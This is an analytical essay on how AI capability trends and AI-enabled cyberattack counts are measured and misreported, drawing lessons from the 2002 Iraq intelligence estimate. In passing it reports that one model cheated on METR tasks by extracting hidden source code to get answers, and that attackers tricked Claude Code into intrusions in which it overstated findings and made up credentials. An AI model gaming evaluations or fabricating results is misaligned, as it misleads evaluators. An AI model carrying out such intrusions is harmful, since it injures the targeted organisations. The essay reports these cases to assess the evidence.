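To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. In January the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

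Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its horizon. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could have been real or a statistical artifact.

With so few hard tasks, even the results on easy ones can change the estimate. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then be steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about 7 hours. The required success rate makes a larger difference. At 80% instead of 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is little more than an hour, so "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" is a poor summary of METR's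 result.

In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An ordinary test score near its ceiling understates growth, but a time horizon near the length of METR's longest tasks can be too high or too low, because the fitted curve extends beyond those tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol created a different problem in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its standard harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

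| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied doubling time since Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 198 days |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 57 days |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | under 38 days |

The last column uses the January figure for Opus 4.5 and the date of METR's post. These doubling times shouldn't be quoted as findings because METR considers none of the three horizons robust. METR relied partly on other scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a judgment based partly on the trend can't also be new evidence for it.

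### What readers could do with METR's records

METR publishes its data and analysis code, a dated log of changes, and a list of some notable models it has not measured. In August 2026 that list included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its series as a complete record of the most capable models. These disclosures let outsiders redo the analysis with different assumptions, and at least two did so in the autumn.

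*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

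The leading models crossed the easy stretch between late 2023 and early 2025, which probably explains some of the rapid growth since 2024. It can't explain all of the growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and the doubling time from there to Opus 4.5 is still about 113 days, though with a very wide error range.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR had averaged the times of successful attempts, or estimated a time where there were none, and treated the result as exact. The reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in those times and for failed human attempts. Including the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

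The formula explains much of the contrast because errors that change all the horizons by a similar factor mostly cancel in the trend, but an error that grows with task length would not. For example, if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the trend would understate growth at the top end. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

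Noise in the task lengths could have the opposite effect. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within about a factor of four of the time people actually took. The lengths of the longest tasks in such a set are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models more than those of older ones. METR's rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36% but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. The doubling time is therefore robust to the variations ErnestScribbler tried, but may not be robust to every error in the human times.

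For METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its internal capability index, which combines benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The interval excludes 1, so the index's growth did speed up if the analysis is sound. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully check the report.

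METR also attributes most of the acceleration to AI. To check this, a reader has to know how fast money, staff and computing power were growing as well. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement with a redacted report.

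On 20 November METR published a further update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure higher levels of capability, but anyone who joins the November results to the January series needs a way to compare results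 across the two sets of tasks. A trend in coding should also not be treated as a trend in research judgment.

### Revised trends in cybersecurity and mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, new results were above both trends.

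Results above a trend line are evidence that forecasts based on the line were too low, but they don't establish a new rate of growth. Capabilities may have jumped once and then continue to grow at the old pace, or growth may have become permanently faster. Telling these apart requires results from several later models. Readers also need to know whether the tasks, token budgets and choice of models stayed the same between estimates. The institute's own tests have shown how much a larger token budget can improve performance, so larger budgets for newer models could account for some of the apparent acceleration.

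Epoch AI, a research group, changed the questions in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

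A chart that joins 5% to 97.6% combines results from two different tests. Correcting a faulty answer key can raise a score without any change in the model, but here the corrections can't explain the whole rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best early model had solved all of them without getting credit, its true score would have been about 47%, still far below Astra's. Running an early model on the corrected problems would be a better check. Tier 4 is also of little use for measuring further growth, since even a much better model than Astra could gain only 2.4 points.

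### Extending a trend into the future

A description of a past trend is about models that already exist, and outsiders can check it against data. An extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue. Writers often move from one to the other without saying so, for example when they write that the horizon "doubles every three months" but mean that it did so over the past two years.

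The choice of window greatly affects an extrapolation. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025, METR's three doubling times imply horizons of about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later. They imply about 10, 13 and 19 hours for 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The two slower forecasts therefore look too low, although the result is at the edge of what the suite can measure.

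The best argument for extrapolating is that safeguards take time to build. A developer that waits until a test detects a dangerous capability may have only weeks to prepare. Planning for no growth is also a forecast, and recent history gives little reason to believe it. METR's trend has also lasted for years. METR found that an exponential fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

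The argument for describing a trend without forecasting from it is that a good fit to past data is weak evidence of when growth will slow, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where growth would stop. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely.

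Naam argues that extrapolations of benchmark trends have already failed to predict performance on real work. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the charts he criticises contain no new measurements of task length. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's capability index into an estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. An estimate like this should be labelled as a conversion, because it depends on the index, the conversion method and the assumption that the index and task length are still correlated.

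A gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't by itself refute the trend. If real tasks were always 40 times harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, the doubling time would be the same for both, with real work several doublings behind. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

Success rates on longer tasks give a different impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so if the tasks were comparable, the length that agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Capability can therefore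 grow quickly when measured at a low success rate and slowly when measured at a high one, although METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% on its suite.

The comparison depends on which tasks the researchers gave the agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the growth, or learn to give them only suitable jobs, which would exaggerate it. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code, so a shift towards monitoring would raise the average even if the agents were no better at anything. To use such data for a trend, a company would have to publish monthly success rates for each type of task, or keep a fixed sample of past tasks and run each new model on it.

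Forecasts of capability growth can be checked later if forecasters write down what would count as being right. Each forecast needs the date it was made, the exact quantity (including the success rate and task suite), the date it will be checked, and probabilities for a range of outcomes. "Capabilities will keep growing rapidly" is hard to test because it fits almost any result. A more testable forecast is "There is a 70% chance that METR's doubling time will be below 4.5 months at the end of 2026." One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and this forecast would score 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it helps to keep old forecasts public and date every revision.

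The 70% is the total probability that traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* at one point gave to doubling times below 4.5 months. The rules specify the resolution date and refer to a published method for fitting the trend. If METR releases a new task suite, the market will use it only if it is "a clear successor" with comparable difficulty for tasks of the same length. Traders could easily dispute whether METR's November update, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, meets that condition.

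## What reported incidents can show about a growing threat

Test scores can show that models are becoming more capable. Analysts need evidence from real incidents to show that more people are attacking with AI, that more of them succeed or that they do more harm. Nobody has a complete list of these incidents, so analysts work from cases that someone noticed, linked to AI and made public.

### How a count can double while attacks stay level

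The number of cases on record depends on four things:

observed cases = actual cases × share detected × share attributed to AI × share reported.

Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 break-ins a year. Investigators detect 20% of them, recognise the use of AI in half of those, and publish 80% of the cases they recognise. The public record then has 80 cases. The next year, better monitoring raises detection to 40% and nothing else changes. The record for that year has 160 cases, twice as many, even though the number of break-ins using AI is still 1,000.

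Several smaller changes together can raise the count by more than this because the shares multiply. If detection had risen only to 30%, but investigators had also recognised AI in 75% of the detected cases and published all of those, the record would have had 225 cases, almost three times as many as the year before. The count can also hide a real increase. If attacks doubled to 2,000 but attackers hid so well that detection fell to 10%, the record would still have 80 cases.

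A count is more informative if analysts know roughly what share of cases they were missing at the start. In the example, the first year's record contained 8% of all cases. Even perfect detection, attribution and reporting could have multiplied the count by only 12.5, so a twentyfold rise would mean that actual cases increased by at least 60%.

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that investigators blame AI for attacks that didn't involve it. Those false cases add to the count, and there may be more of them when AI is in the news.

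### Out of how many, and by which definition

If recorded attacks involving AI rise from 80 to 160 from one year to the next while all recorded attacks rise from 1,000 to 2,000, AI's share stays at 8%. To find out whether AI users have become more likely to attack, an analyst needs a different denominator, such as the number of users or the amount of traffic.

The definition of "AI-enabled" matters just as much. It could cover only attacks in which an AI agent ran the intrusion, or it could also include those in which someone drafted an email with a chatbot, or even every attack by a group that has ever used AI. Under the broadest definition, the count rises almost automatically as more groups try AI. For example, two gangs might each carry out 100 attacks a year, with one using AI in 2024 and both using it in 2025. The count would double from 100 to 200, although neither gang attacked more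 often and the second may have used AI only to translate its ransom notes.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a widely quoted figure from the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. Because "AI-enabled" describes the attackers rather than the attacks, the rise could reflect more attacks by the same groups, more groups adopting AI, or better recognition of groups that already used it. CSIS adds that most of these attacks relied on existing methods.

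### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of the four named authors work at MIT's Sloan business school, and two at Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for measuring cyber risk.

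Readers can reconstruct both numbers from the paper's tables. One table lists ten "AI-associated" ransomware groups, whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the ten also appear in a list of "AI-enabled" groups, and all the attacks by those eight add up to 2,272. The 80.83% is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by the ten, and the total leaves out attacks by any other group. If the researchers had counted all ten groups as AI users, as the table's title implies, the result would have been 100%.

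The same table also has figures for 2023, which allow a comparison:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the eight "AI-enabled" groups | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Attacks by all ten groups | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Share | 82.2% | 80.8% |

Siegel and colleagues wrote of a "surge in AI-driven ransomware attacks". In their data, the eight groups carried out ten more attacks in 2024 than in 2023, but their share of attacks fell.

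The evidence that these groups used AI is also weak. For four of the eight groups, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the list's footnotes cite advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, points out that none of the advisories mentions AI. For another group, Akira, the footnote cites a page titled as a warning about AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is after the period in question.

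The evidence is stronger for two of the groups. FunkSec acknowledged developing some of its code with AI, and leaked chats from Black Basta show members discussing using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages, according to CSIS. Together the two groups carried out 263 of the 2,811 attacks, or 9%. FunkSec alone accounts for under 3%. Even these percentages could overstate the share of attacks that used AI, because a group that sometimes uses AI may not use it in every attack.

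The paper makes a similar mistake about phishing. Siegel and colleagues state that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022, but they cite a press release announcing a 1,265% rise in phishing emails since ChatGPT launched. The timing alone can't show how many of those emails AI wrote.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in the autumn of 2025. He noted that it described even Emotet, malware defunct for years, as AI-driven. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper and posted a note that it was being updated (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*). By then, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) and the trade press had restated the figure as the share of attacks "powered by" AI. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from a related article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three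 pillars for defense*, and an editor's note explaining the removal was still there in May 2026.

Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is sensible, but it undermines the first, since the researchers couldn't know that use was increasing without a way to measure it.

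The critics' own experience is also limited evidence. Beaumont has said that he has never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other practitioners agreed, according to Gooding. But incident responders mostly examine the victims' systems, and a chatbot's phishing email may look just like a person's. Although the critics showed that the 80% figure has no support, they did not show that the true share is small.

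### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Investigators at an AI company can see what attackers asked the model to do, which incident responders usually can't. Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

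The attackers had tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a "small number" of cases. Anthropic claimed that the AI carried out most stages of the attack on its own, from finding weaknesses to stealing data, with people doing only 10–20% of the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* points to a caveat in Anthropic's report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

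A percentage of work also depends on the unit. An operator might type 1% of the commands but make all the important decisions, such as picking every target and approving every break-in. A company that reports such a figure should state whether it counted commands, hours or decisions, and how it counted them.

The main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Beaumont told CyberScoop that the report had none and that the techniques it described were "all off-the-shelf". BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

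The complaint about missing indicators is justified, whatever reasons Anthropic may have had for withholding them. With indicators, other security firms could have searched for the same attackers and perhaps confirmed the intrusions. But they couldn't have confirmed how much of the work the AI did. The best evidence for that is in Anthropic's records of the attackers' sessions, which an independent reviewer would have to read.

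The objection that an attack used only off-the-shelf techniques is weaker, because such an attack can still be a new kind of threat if an AI system operates the tools faster and more cheaply than people could.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have publicly confirmed the campaign. CSIS describes it as one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, but mentions no evidence other than Anthropic's disclosure. If Anthropic's account is accurate, such an attack has happened at least once, but a single case can't establish a trend. The announcement also claimed that cyber capabilities were doubling in six months, but Anthropic based that claim on evaluations of models, so it isn't evidence that attacks were doubling too.

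### What one company can learn from its own platform

Ten months later Anthropic published a much larger collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says the 2025 espionage group's methods have since spread to "every class of actors we investigated".

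In one case, a single politically motivated, French-speaking hacker targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and used AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used agents to monitor whether security software detected their malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until it escaped detection.

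These accounts are easier to check than the one from 2025. Anthropic lists indicators of compromise for several of the hacking cases and notes that Microsoft separately described how the Russian-linked group reached guests through hotel Wi-Fi. An outside investigative project, All Eyes on Wagner, supplied the tip that led to the discovery of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and helped confirm who was behind it.

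The cases are therefore fairly good evidence that individuals and small groups have used AI agents to attack many victims at once. Anthropic also claims that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier. Server addresses and a list of victims can't confirm this claim, because it is a judgment about what would have happened without AI.

The cases also can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they "aren't typical misuse." It reports that AI carried out or coordinated a majority of the hacking operations it describes, but that majority could result from the selection. Suppose a company disrupts 1,000 operations, 20 of them run largely by AI, and publishes the 12 most notable, including eight of those 20. AI would have largely run two-thirds of the published operations but only 2% of the total.

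Comparing these reports with each other is risky for the same reason. Anthropic's first threat report discussed one commercial influence network, and the new one details nine influence operations. The increase could reflect more operations, more investigators or a longer report. The period the new report covers is also unclear. The introduction refers to the past eight months and the hacking section to the past six, although that section's cases run from December to August, which is nine calendar months. A monthly rate would be 50% higher if calculated over six months rather than nine.

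Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own platform. If 500 attackers used AI in each of two years, but the share using Claude rose from 10% to 20%, the company could find twice as many attackers even though the total hadn't changed. Its count could also fall because banned users moved to another company's model or ran one on their own computers. PromptLock, ransomware that researchers discovered in August 2025, worked with a locally hosted model, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so no AI company could have seen its prompts.

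Theft and fraud make the count even less reliable. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign on stolen access keys, which mixed his traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. In another case, a reseller sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so even a criminal who confesses to having used Claude could be mistaken.

Anthropic's account of hacking trends doesn't give the total number of operations it disrupted or the number of users it monitored. Anthropic could show how known misuse of Claude changes over time by publishing, for example, the number of accounts it bans for hacking each month per million active accounts, along with any changes in its rules or monitoring. To estimate misuse of AI in general, analysts would need comparable figures from other companies and some way to account for models that people run themselves.

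Anthropic cannot see what happens to an influence operation's material after it is published, so it relies on outside research to judge the effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little response. An operation in the Central African Republic reached a real audience because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Counting articles would have made the agency's operation look far more influential than it was.

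### Which of CSIS's doubts still hold

CSIS published its analysis in the spring of 2026, before most of these cases became public. CSIS argued that AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible, but that the evidence did not support three other, more dramatic claims.

CSIS disputed the claim that autonomous AI attacks were already widespread, calling them "largely aspirational". It considered a breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. In that case, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but still directed every stage. That description now looks out of date, because Anthropic describes several operations in which agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data for hours or days with minimal supervision. However, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious intrusions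 they directed every step.

CSIS also doubted that AI was producing new malware or zero-day exploits at scale. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The Chinese-speaking group's agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, and the hacktivist used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw against at least four websites. These cases weaken CSIS's claim but don't refute it, because they involve few groups and Anthropic calls the agents' findings only "possible".

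The third doubt, about whether AI had changed the basic methods of cybercrime, is still well founded. Anthropic agrees that the attacks in its report are familiar, such as phishing and logging in with stolen passwords, and that the change is in their cost.

The new evidence on the prevalence of autonomous attacks is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic can truthfully report that a practice has spread to every class of actor if it has found just one spy agency, one criminal gang and one activist who use it.

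### What an incident-based trend claim should record

Seven pieces of information would let a reader check most claims that reported incidents show a growing threat. In this invented example, an email provider found 40 AI-written phishing campaigns in the first half of one year and 90 in the first half of the next.

| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Collection method | Who looked for cases, where and how | "We ran automatic filters on two million mailboxes and followed up customers' complaints." |
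| Inclusion rule | What counts as one case, and which cases the report leaves out | "A campaign counts once, however many emails it sends. We include every campaign we found." |
| Period | Start and end dates, and whether they refer to the attack, its discovery or its publication | "January to June in 2025 and 2026, by the date of the first email." |
| Denominator | All attacks, users or traffic from which the cases come | "We found 400 phishing campaigns of all kinds in 2025 and 500 in 2026." |
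| AI's role | What the AI did, and the least that counts as AI-enabled | "AI wrote the message. We exclude campaigns in which it only translated or corrected one." |
| Confidence in attribution | The evidence that AI was involved and, separately, the evidence for who was responsible | "We are confident about AI in three-quarters of cases, where we found leftover prompts or chatbot text. We make no claim about who the senders were." |
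| Changes in detection | New tools, staff, rules or data sources, and their effect on earlier figures | "We introduced a better filter in January 2026. On stored emails from 2025, it identified AI in 28 more of the 400 campaigns." |

The provider could accurately announce in a press release that it found 125% more AI-written campaigns. But with the new filter applied to both years, the number rises by 32%, from 68 to 90. Their share of all campaigns rises from 17% to 18%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent growth came from the filter, and most of the rest came from an overall increase in phishing.

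Keeping old data makes this correction possible. If privacy rules or costs prevent that, the provider can run the old and new filters side by side for a few months and publish both results, much as METR did when it changed its test suite.

Two organisations can roughly estimate how many campaigns they both missed by comparing their lists. If one finds 60 campaigns, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The lists contain 80 different campaigns, so about 20 were missed. This assumes that a campaign on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If the organisations look in the same places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. They also need to share enough indicators to recognise when a campaign is on both lists. Otherwise, adding the lists together would give 110 campaigns instead of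 80.

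## How unsupported trends enter threat assessments, and the sourcing rules against them

The people who write threat assessments rarely collect the incident data or run the tests themselves. They work from other people's summaries, and officials and journalists then summarise the assessments. Each summary can omit a caveat or turn a claim about one moment into a claim about a trend without new evidence.

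The 2002 US assessment of Iraq is a good case to study because Senate investigators later got access to the reporting behind it. US intelligence agencies issued the assessment that October as a National Intelligence Estimate, a document meant to give their most authoritative joint view. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the estimate said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". Nobody found such weapons after the 2003 invasion.

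The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that the main judgments in the prewar estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed failures "particularly in analytical trade craft", as PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported. According to the committee's report, its staff interviewed more than 200 people and examined tens of thousands of pages. They asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the estimate and, to limit hindsight, ignored postwar discoveries as far as they could until they had finished with the prewar material.

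### How "could have" became "likely"

UN inspectors found that Iraq had failed to account for some growth medium, the material in which laboratories grow bacteria. They said that if Iraq had used this medium, it "could have produced about three times as much" anthrax as it had admitted to. In a speech on 7 October 2002, President Bush said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq "had likely produced two to four times that amount". He called this a massive stockpile of biological weapons that Iraq had never accounted for. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) cites the speech as an example of small changes in wording that turn a minor threat into a dire one.

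The speech presented a possibility as a probability and missing growth medium as missing weapons. The number hardly changed, so a fact-checker who compared only the figures would have missed both errors. In Britain, an official inquiry led by Lord Butler found a similar problem: the government's dossier may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. The Carnegie Endowment calls that remark a great understatement.

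A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability is easy to misreport in the same way. Writers can also drop the caveats from reassuring findings, turning "the trial found no significant uplift" into "AI gives no uplift" even if the trial was too small to detect a large effect.

### Reading intentions from factories

The estimate judged that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily to support" weapons production, and that it had renovated and expanded biological facilities with both civilian and military uses. The biological sites the committee examined included two vaccine plants and a castor oil plant. A larger vaccine plant gives a government more capacity to grow microbes, but an analyst needs separate evidence, such as orders or internal plans, to show what the government intends to grow.

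Satellite images reported by the Washington Post in October 2024 raise the same problem. They show construction at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military site that worked on biological weapons during the Cold War. Several of the ten new buildings have features of laboratories for extremely dangerous pathogens. Russian officials describe the expansion as biodefence. The images can't show whether that is true, because a laboratory for defensive research would need many of the same features as one for weapons research.

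An evaluation of an AI model may likewise show that the model could help a terrorist group, but not whether any group wants that help. A writer who goes from "models can now do this" to "terrorists are turning to AI" has moved from capability to intent, and needs evidence about terrorists.

### Judgments stacked on judgments

The Senate committee's fourth conclusion, which OnTheIssues reproduces, describes a "layering" effect in parts of the estimate. Analysts built new assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments".

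When a conclusion depends on several independent judgments all being correct, their probabilities multiply, as they do for the steps of an attack. If there are five judgments and each has a 70% chance of being correct, the conclusion has only a 17% chance. An analyst could honestly call each judgment "likely", call the conclusion "likely" too, and be wrong about five times out of six.

The calculation changes if the judgments depend on each other. Five judgments that all rest on one informant may all be right or all be wrong, so the probability of the conclusion could be as high as 70%, but they would then amount to only one piece of evidence. To tell whether the judgments are independent, a reader has to know which sources each one rests on.

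Three of the estimate's judgments about chemical weapons show how layers could form: that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry to support weapons, that it had resumed producing mustard gas and nerve agents, and that it probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year". The last phrase is a trend claim. Yet in the same sentence, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. They could hardly have measured a year's growth in it, so the claim presumably depended on the judgment that production had resumed.

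Another trend claim rested on the absence of UN inspectors from Iraq. The estimate judged that without them, Iraq had "probably" intensified and expanded its research on biological weapons. The inspectors' departure may have given Iraq an opportunity to do more, but it was not evidence that Iraq had done so. It also left the agencies with less information, which should have made them less certain in both directions. The agencies also judged that Iraq's deception was hiding part of its weapons efforts from them. Deception was reasonable to consider, but if analysts explain every gap in the evidence as concealment, nothing they fail to find can count against their theory. Evaluators who suspect an AI model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, likewise need signs of it other than the low score itself.

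The committee also described a "group think" that led people to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and play down contrary evidence. Managers had not encouraged analysts to challenge their assumptions.

Layering can also produce false reassurance. If five independent barriers each have a 70% chance of stopping an attacker, the attacker gets past all five only 0.2% of the time. But if a single skilled recruit or AI system could help with all of them, the barriers would tend to fail together, and the attacker's chance of getting past all five could approach 30%.

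In 1991, the United States had made the opposite mistake and badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. The Heritage Foundation argued that officials therefore understandably accepted more aggressive assessments later. An earlier underestimate is a good reason to check for a similar error, but it is not evidence of what Iraq was doing in 2002.

### Are biological weapons becoming cheap and easy?

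Writers have long disagreed about whether new technology is making it possible for anyone to build biological weapons, and AI has revived the argument. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article sponsored by the US State Department, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue that mass-casualty biological weapons are neither cheap nor easy to produce. Living organisms change and react to handling, so a weapons maker has to learn by trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues therefore consider skill a greater barrier than materials. They add that if developing such weapons were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

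The claim that "biological weapons are easy to make" can be true or false depending on which weapon the writer means. In 1984 amateurs in an Oregon cult carried out a crude attack with salmonella, a common microbe, and poisoned 751 people by contaminating salad bars. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a much more ambitious and well-funded Japanese cult with its own laboratories, tried a harder attack, releasing anthrax in Tokyo, and caused no casualties.

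The historical argument is weaker as a guide to the future. If skill was the main barrier and AI can supply some of it, the past failure rate will understate the risk. A small number of successes may also mean that few groups have tried. To tell whether few groups tried or many tried and failed, analysts need records of attempts. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) reports that the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database of such cases in 2024. The team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

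Arnold and Mauroni, writing in War on the Rocks, object mainly that alarming scenarios draw attention away from existing threats. They contrast headlines about AI-enabled bioweapons with Russia's actual use of chloropicrin, a chemical weapon, in Ukraine. Concerns about AI may be valid, they write, but should not replace attention to existing threats until someone has assessed those concerns beyond a proof of concept. They also report that the government has closed or shrunk several offices with relevant expertise, which leaves fewer people to challenge a dramatic scenario.

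They are right to warn against treating the possible as plausible, but they also make an unsupported trend claim. They conclude, without offering measurements, that threats from unconventional weapons have not "become more complex and dangerous". Given the gaps they describe in the data, it's hard to see how anyone could be sure.

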